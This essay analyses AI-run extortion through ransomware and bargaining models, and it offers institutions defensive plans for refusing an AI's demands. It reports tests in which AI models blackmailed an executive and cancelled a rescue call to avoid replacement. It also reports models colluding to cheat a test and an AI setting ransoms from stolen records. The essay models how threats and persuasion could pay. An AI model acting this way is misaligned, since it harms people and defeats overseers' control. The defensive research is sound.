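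Better backups and promises to refuse can deter ransomware gangs, but they deter less well when attacks are cheap. In the earlier example, better backups that cut W to $250,000 made a $100,000 attack unprofitable. The same victim could still pay about $83,000, so a $1,000 attack would remain profitable even though the backups had reduced the ransom. An institution with a W of $400,000 could deter a $100,000 attack if its promise to refuse convinced the gang that its chance of paying was below 75 per cent. To deter a $1,000 attack, it would have to bring that estimate below 0.75 per cent.

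An AI that makes its own demand may not need to break in. In Anthropic's test, the fictional company had given the model access to its email and was paying for the computers it ran on, so the only downside for the model was the risk of being caught.

If threats became very easy to make, several attackers might threaten the same victim at once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a "threat auction" and tentatively argues that it would work badly for the attackers. If a victim pays one of them, the others can still carry out their threats, so paying offers less protection and refusing becomes more attractive. This is conjecture, although Klue's customers faced something like it when a second criminal group turned out to have their data.

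### Reading the victim's mail

A gang often has to guess W, while an AI system with access to internal mail could read the budget, the insurance policy and the lawyers' advice. Claude has already used stolen financial records to set ransom amounts, though it is unknown how accurate those amounts were.

An AI that reads internal mail can also learn which person to threaten. Suppose exposure of a secret would cost a systems administrator $200,000. If he quietly gives the AI the access it wants, there is a one in ten chance that his employer will find out and dismiss him, a loss he values at $300,000. Giving in therefore costs him $30,000 on average, far less than exposure, so he does it, even if the access could cost his employer $5 million. A policy against paying ransoms would not change his choice, because the company never learns of the demand. In the blackmail tests, AI models threatened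 a single executive, but whether real employees would give in is conjecture.

In the kidnapping model, a poor victim has some protection. Cartwright and colleagues show that a criminal should never demand more money than the victim can raise, however much the victim values the files. That protection disappears when the demand is for access, because an administrator with only $5,000 in savings may hold the password to every system.

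### Pressure through conversation

AI systems may also be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to persuade volunteers in written conversations. On policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In another experiment, each volunteer could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

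AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Volunteers mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a victim might struggle to judge an attacker's description of what it has stolen.

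The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. That fading would come too late to help a victim with 72 hours to decide. But the volunteers were paid to take part and nobody threatened them. An executive facing blackmail has far more at stake and more reason to distrust the writer, so it is conjecture that the observed persuasive advantage would extend to coercion.

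In the kidnapping model, an AI could use persuasion to raise *a*, the victim's estimate of how dangerous it is to hold back. If an attacker convinces a victim with $1 million at stake that *a* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the attacker's best demand rises from about $333,000 to $474,000, even if the attacker is no more likely to do harm. Stalling could also backfire, since an AI may gain from every extra message.

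### Binding an attacker with software

An attacker can also raise *a* by making the harm automatic. The most detailed model of this is about Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network in which computers called validators check transactions. A validator's owner deposits 32 ETH, the network's currency, and the network destroys part of the deposit if the validator seems to cheat, a penalty called slashing. Each validator has a signing key, which must stay online, and a withdrawal key, which the owner can keep offline. A criminal who steals only the signing key cannot take the deposit, but can trigger slashing by making the validator misbehave.

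*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a criminal could demand a ransom. He sets a price and a deadline, and publishes a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it under fixed conditions. The victim can deposit the ransom with the contract and sign the validator out of the network. The contract pays the criminal if the validator leaves without a penalty, and refunds the victim if slashing happens anyway. If the victim never deposits the money, the criminal triggers slashing at the deadline.

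The contract lets the criminal assure the victim that he will let the validator go, because once the money is in it, he gets paid only if he does. The victim should therefore be willing to pay up to the loss from slashing, minus the cost of raising the money. Both sides can estimate that loss quite well from public records, so the criminal also knows W.

A validator loses more when others are slashed around the same time. The basic penalty is 1 ETH of a 32 ETH deposit, but a further penalty takes a percentage of the deposit equal to three times the percentage of the network's total deposits recently slashed. If a criminal threatened validators holding a sixth of the network's deposits and then had them all slashed, each would lose another 16 ETH. If some victims refused, refusing could therefore become more expensive for the rest.

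The contract does less to make the threat itself credible. If slashing costs the criminal anything, he would do better to walk away once the victim has refused, just as Alice would. Bhudia and colleagues think the network's reward for reporting a cheating validator would probably cover his costs, although someone else might report it first. He could also set up an automatic switch that triggers slashing if the victim tries to leave without paying. I infer all of this from the model, since the paper describes no real attack of this kind.

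An AI could commit itself to a blackmail threat with software much simpler than the Ethereum contract, such as a program that sends an email at 5 p.m. unless the AI cancels it. But it could not commit itself in the same way to keeping the secret if the victim complies. The Ethereum contract works because a validator's exit from the network is permanent and visible to anyone, whereas nobody can see whether an AI has deleted every copy of a secret.

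Bhudia and colleagues also analyze a weaker scheme in which the criminal keeps the key and sells only a promise not to use it for a fixed period. When the period ends, he can demand more. A victim who foresees this will pay less each time, because the instalments together should not exceed the loss from slashing. A naive victim may pay nearly the full amount upfront and then face a second demand. An AI that stays in place after a concession is in much the same position as this criminal. Its victim may be worse off, because the limit on total payments assumes a fixed possible loss, which extra access would increase.

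An automatic threat can also be carried out after the victim has complied, as could happen if a server failure stopped the AI cancelling its email. In the kidnapping model, this raises b, the chance of harm after payment. With a at 0.9 and b at 30 per cent, the best demand on a W of $1 million is about $332,000, almost the same as with an a of 0.5 and a b of zero. An AI that makes its threat more believable may therefore gain nothing if it also makes its assurance less believable.

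### Copies and reputation

Gangs usually return files because they want future victims to pay. Whether an AI has a similar reason depends partly on its copies. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, and what one does is good evidence of what the others would do. Researchers can test a model in the same situation a hundred times, which nobody can do with a human gang, so victims could know more about a model's habits than they knew about LockBit's.

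A shared record gives a copy of an AI a reason to keep its word only if it cares what happens to the other copies. Some evidence suggests that models can act together. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a group of its models swapped notes on a secret message board about how to cheat on a test. But cooperating on a task is very different from one copy giving something up so that victims will trust another.

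If copies cared about each other, their assurances and threats would both be more believable. A copy facing certain shutdown might carry out a threat so that people would take the next copy's threats seriously. Conceding to one copy could also encourage the others, much as paying a ransom encourages attacks on later victims. These effects are conjecture. A reputation might not last long, since later models may behave differently. Later Claude models, which were trained differently, scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail tests.

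### When there is nothing left to lose

Human criminals risk prison, and the kidnapping model includes that risk. An attack is worthwhile only if

[a/(1 + a)] × W > (1 − q)G + qX

where q is the chance of capture, X is what capture would cost the criminal and G is again the cost of the attack. Suppose G is $1,000, a is 0.5 and X is equivalent to $500,000. A 1 per cent chance of capture then raises the smallest victim worth attacking from a W of $3,000 to one of about $18,000. As AI makes attacks cheaper, fear of capture becomes a larger part of what deters human criminals.

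An AI that expects to be wiped at 5 p.m. may not fear punishment, because it already faces the usual punishment for misconduct. If it values continued operation and sees no other way to get it, even a small chance that the victim gives in could make a threat worthwhile. This is an inference, and it assumes the AI weighs outcomes at all. In the blackmail tests, no model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. That result fits the inference but does not show that the models reasoned this way.

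Having nothing to lose does not give an AI a reason to carry out its threat. Once the operator has refused and the wipe is certain, sending the email can't prevent it. But the AI also loses nothing by sending it, so the operator can't count on restraint as Bob could when Alice had $500 at stake. If the AI sends the email before the deadline, it gives up leverage it could still have used. A threat from an AI facing shutdown is therefore most dangerous when the AI has already automated it or wants to do the harm for another reason.

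An AI would have more to lose if shutdown were not final, perhaps because its developer kept a copy and might run it again. Whether that would change its behaviour is conjecture.

### Who commits first

Whoever visibly commits first wins, whether Alice with her timer or Bob with his bond. If each commits without seeing what the other has done, both lose.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 as a commitment race. Each side gains by committing before the other does, so it has a reason to commit before thinking carefully. It may also avoid learning about the other side's commitments, since finding out that the other had committed first would give it a reason to yield. In the worst outcome, both sides commit to incompatible positions and suffer harm that neither wanted.

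Software can commit itself within seconds to carrying out a threat, while a board may need days to meet. An institution can still commit first by adopting a policy of refusing demands before it installs the AI system. It would lose that advantage if the system already had a fixed disposition to carry out threats, whether from training or from an earlier commitment by another copy.

Better prediction may not help the side that has it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two programs that can read each other's code. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might make no threat. But the threatener might just as plausibly commit to doing harm, and the target, foreseeing that, might give in. The essay finds no clear solution. It also reports an argument that people benefit if an AI can predict them but they can't predict it, because the AI can see that their commitments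 are real, while they can't tell whether the AI's are.

An institution whose mail an AI can read is in a similar position. If the board has given up the power to concede, the AI can see this in the minutes and has less reason to make a threat. If the board has announced a firm policy while privately planning exceptions, the AI can see that too. Access to internal mail would thus hurt institutions that are bluffing but help those that mean what they say. This is an inference, and it assumes the AI reads the relevant documents and acts on them.

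### Would an AI leave a firm refuser alone?

Some decision theorists argue that an agent known to ignore threats will rarely receive any, because nobody gains by threatening it. On this view, Bob should choose the policy he would have wanted before he knew whether anyone would threaten him, and follow it even if another choice looks better once Alice has started her timer. Theories that recommend this are called updateless, because the agent keeps to its policy after learning of a threat.

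The argument requires refusal to be a very good deterrent. A threat costs Bob $1,000 if he pays, and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice carries it out. If Alice carries out every threat she still makes, refusal saves Bob money only if it prevents more than nine in ten of the threats he would otherwise receive. If she carries out only half the threats she still makes, it has to prevent more than eight in ten.

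One objection is that the AI may not be predicting how its target will respond. If a model makes threats because it is acting out a story about a cornered AI, it may threaten someone known for refusing as readily as anyone else. Anthropic varied the model's goals and prospects, but apparently not whether the executive had a reputation for refusing. Adding a memo about his refusal policy to some runs would be an easy way to test whether that matters.

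Just as a target can commit to refusing demands, a threatener can commit to carrying out its threats despite refusals. If both do so, neither has any reason to yield, and the commitment race ends in harm. An AI might find this gamble attractive if it expects most people to give in eventually.

Institutions would also have to decide what counts as a threat. An agent might refuse to continue a task until someone fixes a dangerous fault. If the institution treats every such refusal as blackmail, it will ignore useful warnings. If the two sides disagree about the baseline for judging threats, each could believe it is resisting coercion by the other.

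The ransomware record offers only modest support for the argument that refusal deters threats. Clop returned in 2025 after a campaign in which Coveware recorded no payments, and attacks overall have risen while payment rates have fallen. Gangs that rely on average returns across many victims cannot respond to one victim's firmness, but an AI inside a single institution could. The argument therefore supports having a refusal policy, but it doesn't justify assuming that no threats will come.

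### The four conditions

A refusal policy can deter only attackers who know about it, and an AI system may learn of it more easily than a gang does. The system could read the policy in internal documents, and an agent working for criminals could check the policies of thousands of possible victims with little effort. This partly answers the lottery objection, which depends on gangs not studying individual victims before they attack. But when an attack takes almost no resources, the agent may go ahead despite a refusal policy.

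Whether an AI believes an institution will refuse its demands depends on whether the institution's refusal policy is real. An AI that can see who has the authority to make exceptions will judge the policy by that authority rather than by a public statement. A threat to one employee raises a separate question, because a company's firmness is not evidence that the employee will also refuse.

The least certain condition is that an AI would choose targets by expected gain. AI-run extortion should meet it whenever the criminals behind it want money. But an AI trying to avoid shutdown may have only one useful target, the people who can stop the shutdown. In that case, their refusal would not send the AI to another institution, as it might send a gang, but they also could not count on it finding an easier victim.

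Whether an institution can bear the harm depends on what the AI can reach. A company can survive the leak of an embarrassing email, but a hospital might not withstand an AI that controls its medication records. Backups would not undo damage to equipment or injuries to people.

### Which lessons carry over

The comparison gives different answers for criminals who use AI and for an AI with ends of its own:

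| Lesson from ransomware | AI-run extortion for money | An AI's own demand | Basis for the AI's own demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to keep information secret is worth little | Carries over | Carries over, more strongly if the AI stays in place | Inferred |
| Reducing the possible harm reduces the demand | Carries over | Carries over if the demand is divisible | Inferred |
| Good preparation can make an attack unprofitable | Weakens as attacks become cheaper | Weakens, since the AI may already have access | Inferred |
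| Attackers keep promises to protect future income | Weakens if more attackers work alone | Weakens unless copies care about each other | Conjectured |
| Police can sometimes recover a payment | Carries over | Fails if the victim has released a model | Inferred |
| Talking to the attacker can buy time | Weakens if an AI does the talking | May reverse | Conjectured |
| Much of the harm from paying falls on others | Carries over | May reverse, since the same institution faces the next demand | Inferred |

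Most existing advice still applies to AI-run extortion. The criminals still need a way to collect money, police can still trace it, and sanctions and no-payment rules still cover the victim. A working backup is just as useful whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. The main change is that smaller victims may need the advice. Attackers who once needed a victim with $300,000 at stake may be able to profit from one with a few thousand, and a victim that small is unlikely to have a lawyer, a negotiator or a tested plan.

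## Making refusal credible before, during and after a demand

An institution can make most of the preparations for refusing before anyone makes a demand. Once a demand arrives, the people in charge may have only a day or two to decide, with little reliable information and strong reasons to give in. The procedure below leaves them as few decisions as possible. Most of the evidence for it comes from ransomware, since there is apparently no record of an institution refusing an AI's own demand.

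### Deciding what to refuse

A refusal rule should list what the institution will not concede under any threat. Criminals mainly demand money, but for an AI system the list should include keeping the system running, giving it more computing power or wider access, releasing a copy of it, and staying silent about what it has done. Such a list is harder to write than a general promise never to give in to blackmail, but with only the promise, staff would have to decide under pressure whether it applied.

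An AI system's refusals to work are harder to classify, because some are useful warnings. An institution can treat a threat to do harm as coercion and a refusal to continue as a breakdown. In a breakdown, it switches to its fallback and investigates the complaint.

An AI might also attach a threat to a correct complaint. Suppose an agent says its replacement calculates drug doses wrongly, and threatens to publish staff emails unless the hospital cancels the replacement. The hospital should not install a dangerous system just to look firm. It can ask reviewers who do not know about the threat to assess the replacement, and follow their advice. This safeguard fails if the reviewers hear about the threat or the agent has tampered with their evidence.

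### Staying open without the AI

An institution that cannot work without an AI system will struggle to refuse its demands. The institution has to choose which services must continue without the system, and at what level. Duplicating everything is expensive, so a hospital might keep a simple standby system for urgent appointments and use paper for the rest. The best test is to switch the AI off for a day and see what stops working. Colonial Pipeline had good backups but paid the ransom because it didn't know whether they worked.

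A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. A standby agent built on the same model might make the same threat. An agent that can edit the standby system could also disable it, so only people should hold the passwords to the fallback.

Institutions should also reduce the harm an AI could do. A scheduling agent needs access to next week's appointments, but rarely to anyone's full medical history. Restricting its access lowers W, the amount the victim stands to lose, which helps even if the AI doesn't respond to incentives.

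Refusal also requires money that managers can spend immediately, because recovery can cost far more than the ransom, as it did for Change Healthcare. A recovery fund should cover contractors, temporary staff and compensation, and its terms should forbid payments to an attacker. Otherwise, an attacker who learns the balance can estimate how much to demand. Managers may also be tempted to spend the fund on other things if it sits unused for years.

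### Taking the decision out of one person's hands

Colonial's chief executive took advice but decided alone to pay the ransom. Requiring several people to approve any concession is safer. If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of frightening one manager into giving in, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting three managers to give in, provided they decide independently. If each also has an even chance of reporting the threat, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of them will report it.

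*Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses a similar idea, splitting one target into several, but leaves open whether this would help, because an extortionist could threaten each of them separately. Requiring unanimous approval largely solves this problem, since frightening one manager is not enough. But the protection disappears if one administrator can grant the AI access alone, so software that the AI cannot control has to enforce the approval rule.

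An outside body, such as a regulator or a parent company, could also have a veto over concessions. It would be under less pressure than the hospital's managers and harder for the AI to reach. It could still agree to release the victim from its commitment, as the third party in Schelling's house sale might have. It should therefore have written criteria for approving a concession and be required to publish its reasons afterwards.

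The institution should publish its refusal rule before it installs the AI system, so that it commits first. According to a comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a policy of refusal does not protect against a threatener that committed itself while expecting its target to give in. The institution can reduce this risk by including the rule in the AI system's first instructions, though the system might ignore it if it is acting out a story.

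### Making employees hard to blackmail

An AI that cannot influence the board may threaten an employee instead. Governments have the same problem with foreign spies, and one of their main defences is to make people report their vulnerabilities first. US rules require people with access to classified information to report certain foreign contacts and any attempt to blackmail them for that information. Officials who decide on security clearances treat concealed misconduct as a risk because someone could exploit it. They look more favourably on people who have already taken steps to remove that vulnerability.

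In the earlier example, exposure would cost the administrator $200,000, while giving in would cost him $30,000 on average, because he would have a one in ten chance of being caught and losing a $300,000 job. If his employer promised not to dismiss anyone over a secret they report, exposure would cost him only $40,000, mainly through trouble at home, but he would still do better to give in. If closer monitoring also raised his chance of being caught to 50 per cent, giving in would cost him $150,000 on average, and he should report the threat. Monitoring alone would not be enough, because without the promise exposure would still cost him $200,000.

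A harsh employer can make blackmail easier. From 1953 the US government excluded gay people from federal jobs, partly because it thought they were easy to blackmail. But the prospect of dismissal gave blackmailers much of their power. In 1995 an executive order stopped officials from denying security clearances because of sexual orientation alone.

Collecting secrets also creates a target for theft. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. A hospital should therefore ask for disclosures only from the few employees who could grant an AI dangerous access, and keep any notes on paper. For everyone else, someone to call in confidence and a believable promise of leniency are probably enough.

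### When lives are at risk

A hospital may be unable to keep a rule against all concessions if patients would die as a result. But, as with payment bans, a published exception shows an attacker what to threaten. If a hospital never gives in over patient records but gives in one time in five when lives are at risk, an AI that could do either kind of harm has more to gain by threatening lives.

In the most artificial of Anthropic's tests, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the AI could cancel the call for help. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that the models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs on average, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The models made no demand, and they may have recognised the scenario as a test. Even so, a hospital should not assume that an AI would threaten only its data.

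The best protection is to keep such systems away from medication, ventilators and emergency calls, so that they cannot threaten patients' lives. Where that is impossible, the hospital can limit its exception to delaying the shutdown. An outside body might approve a delay of up to 48 hours while staff move patients or switch to manual equipment, after which the shutdown goes ahead. An AI that wanted another year of operation would gain at most about half a per cent of that time. This limit fails if staff cannot make patients safe in two days, because the hospital would then face the same threat again.

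### The first hours of a demand

Whoever receives a demand should report it by telephone or in person, because the AI may be reading email. The response team must then choose between stopping the AI at once and watching it first. Watching could reveal whether the AI has made copies of itself, but also gives it time to make more. If the AI can still carry out the harm it threatened, the team should usually stop it at once.

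The team should tell the police, any regulator that requires notice and the AI's developer. The developer may be able to disable the model and warn other customers. It may also want to play down the episode, so it should not be the only outsider the team tells.

Before anyone wipes the system, technicians should copy its logs, instructions and memory files to storage that it cannot reach. These records may show whether a person ordered the threat, a question still unsettled in the Shambaugh case. This matters because a criminal behind an AI may want money, even if the AI states a different aim. The records are much weaker evidence if the AI could edit the logs.

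One person with no authority to concede should handle all communication. A colleague should check that each message reveals nothing about backups or disagreements. Replies should be brief and infrequent, since AI systems seem to persuade partly by making so many claims. The institution should avoid using a copy of the same model to negotiate, and should end the conversation if it is gaining neither time nor information.

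To judge the threat, staff need to find out whether the AI has the data, whether it can send it outside and whether it has set up an automatic release. They should rely on access logs instead of asking the AI. A hospital can also plant invented patients in its records in advance to help trace any stolen list that contains one. Switching the AI off may stop it from cancelling an automatic release, so technicians should block outgoing traffic first. Blocking traffic won't help if the release program is already running elsewhere.

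The AI's assurance is easier to judge. If the AI has had free access to the internet, the institution should assume that a concession will gain a delay at most.

### After the decision

The institution should tell the people at risk what happened, even if no harm has occurred yet. Keeping a demand secret gives the attacker something else to threaten to reveal. If the institution conceded, it should disclose that too, because other users of the same model may face the same demand. Early disclosure can cause unnecessary alarm if the AI was bluffing, so the institution should specify what investigators have confirmed.

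Patients may suffer from a refusal they had no part in, so the institution should compensate them. But compensating them only after a refusal would give the institution another reason to concede, so it should promise compensation for any release of records, whether it refused or conceded.

An independent reviewer should then publish an account of the incident, as PwC did after the attack on Ireland's health service. The review should judge people by what they knew at the time, because a sensible refusal can still end in a leak and a reckless concession may appear to work. If managers expect blame for every bad outcome, they will prefer quiet concessions and may hide the next demand.

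### A hospital group and its scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to schedule appointments and plans to replace it on Friday. On Tuesday the agent threatens to publish 300,000 patients' records unless the group cancels the replacement. Publication would cost the group $30 million in compensation, legal claims and lost trust.

If the group concedes, it loses $2 million on the cancelled contract and keeps an agent that still has the records. There is a 10 per cent chance that the agent releases them anyway, perhaps by mistake. If the agent does not, there is a one in three chance that a later dispute ends in a release. The total chance of a release is therefore 40 per cent.

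If the group refuses without preparing, staff need days to find all the agent's connections, and the records have a 60 per cent chance of getting out. Weeks of cancelled appointments cost another $9 million. If the group has a tested fallback and can quickly cut the agent off, the chance of a release falls to 20 per cent and the disruption costs $1 million.

| | Concede | Refuse unprepared | Refuse with a fallback |
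|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contract or disruption | $2 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a release | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Average loss from a release | $12 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| Total expected cost | $14 million | $27 million | $7 million |

On these numbers, a prepared group should refuse and an unprepared one should concede. Refusing costs less than conceding only if the group has both the fallback and the quick cut-off. Refusing would cost $19 million with only the fallback and $15 million with only the cut-off.

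The result depends mainly on how much we assume conceding reduces the chance of a release. If the agent's assurance were completely reliable, conceding would cost only $2 million, and even the prepared group should give in, if we ignore later demands and harm to others. The prepared group does better to refuse once the chance of a release after conceding exceeds about 17 per cent. For the unprepared group, that chance would have to exceed 83 per cent. An institution that wants to refuse should therefore spend less effort on guessing whether the AI is honest and more on preparing, so that its decision depends less on the AI's honesty.

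An unprepared group could also pretend to concede, prepare in secret and then refuse. If the agent suspected nothing, this would cost about $11.4 million on average, allowing for the 10 per cent risk of a release while the group prepared. But conceding openly is cheaper once the chance that the agent notices and publishes the records exceeds about 12 per cent, and an agent that reads the hospital's email could easily notice. The deception would also make it harder for people to strike honest bargains with AI systems later.

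Suppose the preparation costs $500,000 a year and saves the group $7 million, compared with conceding, each time a threat comes. Threats alone would justify it only if the group expected at least one every 14 years. But the fallback would also save $8 million in any long outage. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such an outage each year, the preparation is worthwhile even if the yearly chance of a threat is only about 1.4 per cent. For most hospitals, ordinary outages are probably the better reason to prepare.

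These totals leave out deterrence, which would strengthen the case for preparation if the agent could see that the group was ready. They also include harm to patients in the losses from disruption. A hospital that counted only its lost income would underestimate the danger of refusing without preparation.

### Emergency plans, incident reports and shared funds

A hospital can usually switch off a single agent, but an AI that had spread across many networks would be a problem for governments. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation plans, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. RAND has also run exercises in which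 participants act as senior US national security officials during an AI crisis. These help people practise decisions, but they are not an official plan.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already examined whether the US government could detect and respond to such threats, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee released a guide in September 2025 to a narrower problem, security emergencies in generative AI services.

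*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for containing a rogue AI. It separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI is resisting control. For accidents, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. If an AI resists, governments would first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. They would have to eliminate the threat before restoring services, since the AI might have left dormant copies.

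Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if food, medicine and power supplies can survive it, and that such resilience could itself deter an AI. It would be the national equivalent of the hospital's fallback. The argument is plausible but untested, and the most extreme measures could kill many people if officials misjudged the threat.

Some reporting duties are already law. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily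 injury, so a threat to publish hospital records would probably not qualify. The duty to report also falls on the developer, not the hospital.

This gap matters because a failed threat may be the best warning of a worse one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Until the law covers such cases, hospitals could use contracts to require their suppliers to report threats that the same model makes elsewhere.

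There appears to be no shared fund for institutions that refuse an AI's demand. The US Congress created a small fund for serious cyberattacks in 2021, with $20 million a year for five years. The government can use it only after the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident.

A similar fund for hospitals might be affordable. If 100 groups like the one in the example each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of facing the agent's threat, each would need to contribute an average of $70,000 a year to cover the full cost of refusing if they were prepared, or $270,000 if they were not. The fund should therefore require a tested fallback, especially since insured victims in Yin and colleagues' model almost stopped investing in backups. It would also need large reserves, because hospitals using the same AI model might all face threats in the same week.

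### Leaving room for deals

A rule against giving in to threats can still allow some agreements with an AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes people and advanced AI systems towards conflict. An owner has good reason to replace an AI whose goals differ from the owner's, and the AI has good reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would help by itself. They argue that people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and that whatever the AI gained from the right, its owner would lose. Salib and Goldstein would instead give advanced AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Repeated trade would give both sides something to lose from a fight. They acknowledge that a contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since after a serious breach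 there might be nobody left to sue.

This argument works best for an AI that expects to trade for many years. An AI that faces deletion within days has little reason to value future contracts, unless it can still benefit from them after it stops running.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), proposes an approach that might work sooner, in which developers make deals with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have little chance of taking power. A developer would offer such an AI money for a cause it cares about if it revealed its misalignment, stopped sabotaging safety work or pointed out security flaws. Because an AI cannot enforce a contract in court, a foundation with human trustees would hold the money, mostly until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

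The main obstacle to a deal is again credibility, since the AI has to believe that people will deliver what they promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, and that people cannot easily check an AI's promise, such as a promise not to attempt a takeover. It favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. That seems right for a hospital, which could hardly enforce a bargain lasting decades.

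A standing offer can also discourage threats. Suppose an AI values continued operation at 100 and would receive something worth 10 if it accepted replacement peacefully. If making a threat forfeits the offer, the AI gains by threatening only when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Without the offer, an AI with nothing to lose might make a threat with a much smaller chance of success. If requiring three managers' approval has cut that chance to 3 per cent, an offer worth 4 would be enough to discourage the threat.

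A reward offered to an AI for disclosure must not grow with the harm the AI could do, or it becomes a ransom paid in advance. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying an AI for admitting that it is misaligned, and paying more if it supplies compelling evidence. This would reward disclosure, but an AI might also plant a security flaw so that it can be paid for reporting it. The payer should hold back most of the reward until investigators have checked where the flaw came from. An AI that discloses a danger should get its reward even if the institution then shuts it down.

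For a hospital, the simplest version is a guarantee to review any complaint the agent makes before it is replaced. The hospital usually can't promise to preserve the model, because the developer controls it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes replacement less final, though the commitment's effect on models' behaviour is unknown.

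### Limiting the harm when both sides hold firm

An AI may carry out its threat even when a well-prepared institution refuses its demand. Some researchers want to use safe Pareto improvements to make such clashes less harmful without changing who gives way. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would otherwise have behaved.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send an army to demand it or give way, and they fight if both demand it. The numbers show how good each outcome is for Country A and then for Country B:

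| | B demands | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each government leaves the decision to a commission. The governments can agree to send no armies but instruct the commissions to treat both demanding the desert as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should bargain in the same way. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

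If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in one equilibrium of the game, each country's average result would rise from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know that probability to benefit, because they avoid a war whenever there would have been one and every other result stays the same. But they must trust that both commissions will follow their instructions.

The same idea can be applied to threats. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposed giving an agent an extra goal that its owner does not really care about, in the hope that threats would target that goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad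 as the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction in 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the idea to a model worked poorly. Models did much better when they detected a threat against the surrogate goal, translated it into the ordinary threat and answered that threat in a separate conversation. Further training on suitable examples worked about as well, but changed behaviour more in unrelated situations that involved burning money.

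The tests show that a model can treat the two threats alike, at least when it can only give in or refuse, but not that an attacker would switch to the harmless threat. Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money, and she would have to believe that Bob's agent really cares about it. Baumann also points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other.

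The hospital group's case shows how difficult this would be in practice. The board could declare that it would treat the publication of 300,000 invented records as seriously as the publication of the real ones, but the scheduling agent would have no reason to believe it. An AI negotiator with fixed instructions might be more convincing if the scheduling agent could inspect those instructions. The negotiator would then have to respond to both threats in the same way, conceding to the harmless one whenever it would have conceded to the real one.

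Other versions would let the two sides replace a conflict with an outcome that is better for both, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. For example, the hospital might still replace the agent but ask the developer to preserve it, while the agent keeps the records private. But if the agent knew that a failed threat would lead to this compromise, it would have less reason to avoid making threats. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, identifies this as a general problem, because making conflict less harmful may encourage both sides to demand more. The developer could avoid it here by preserving every retired model, whether or not the model had threatened anyone.

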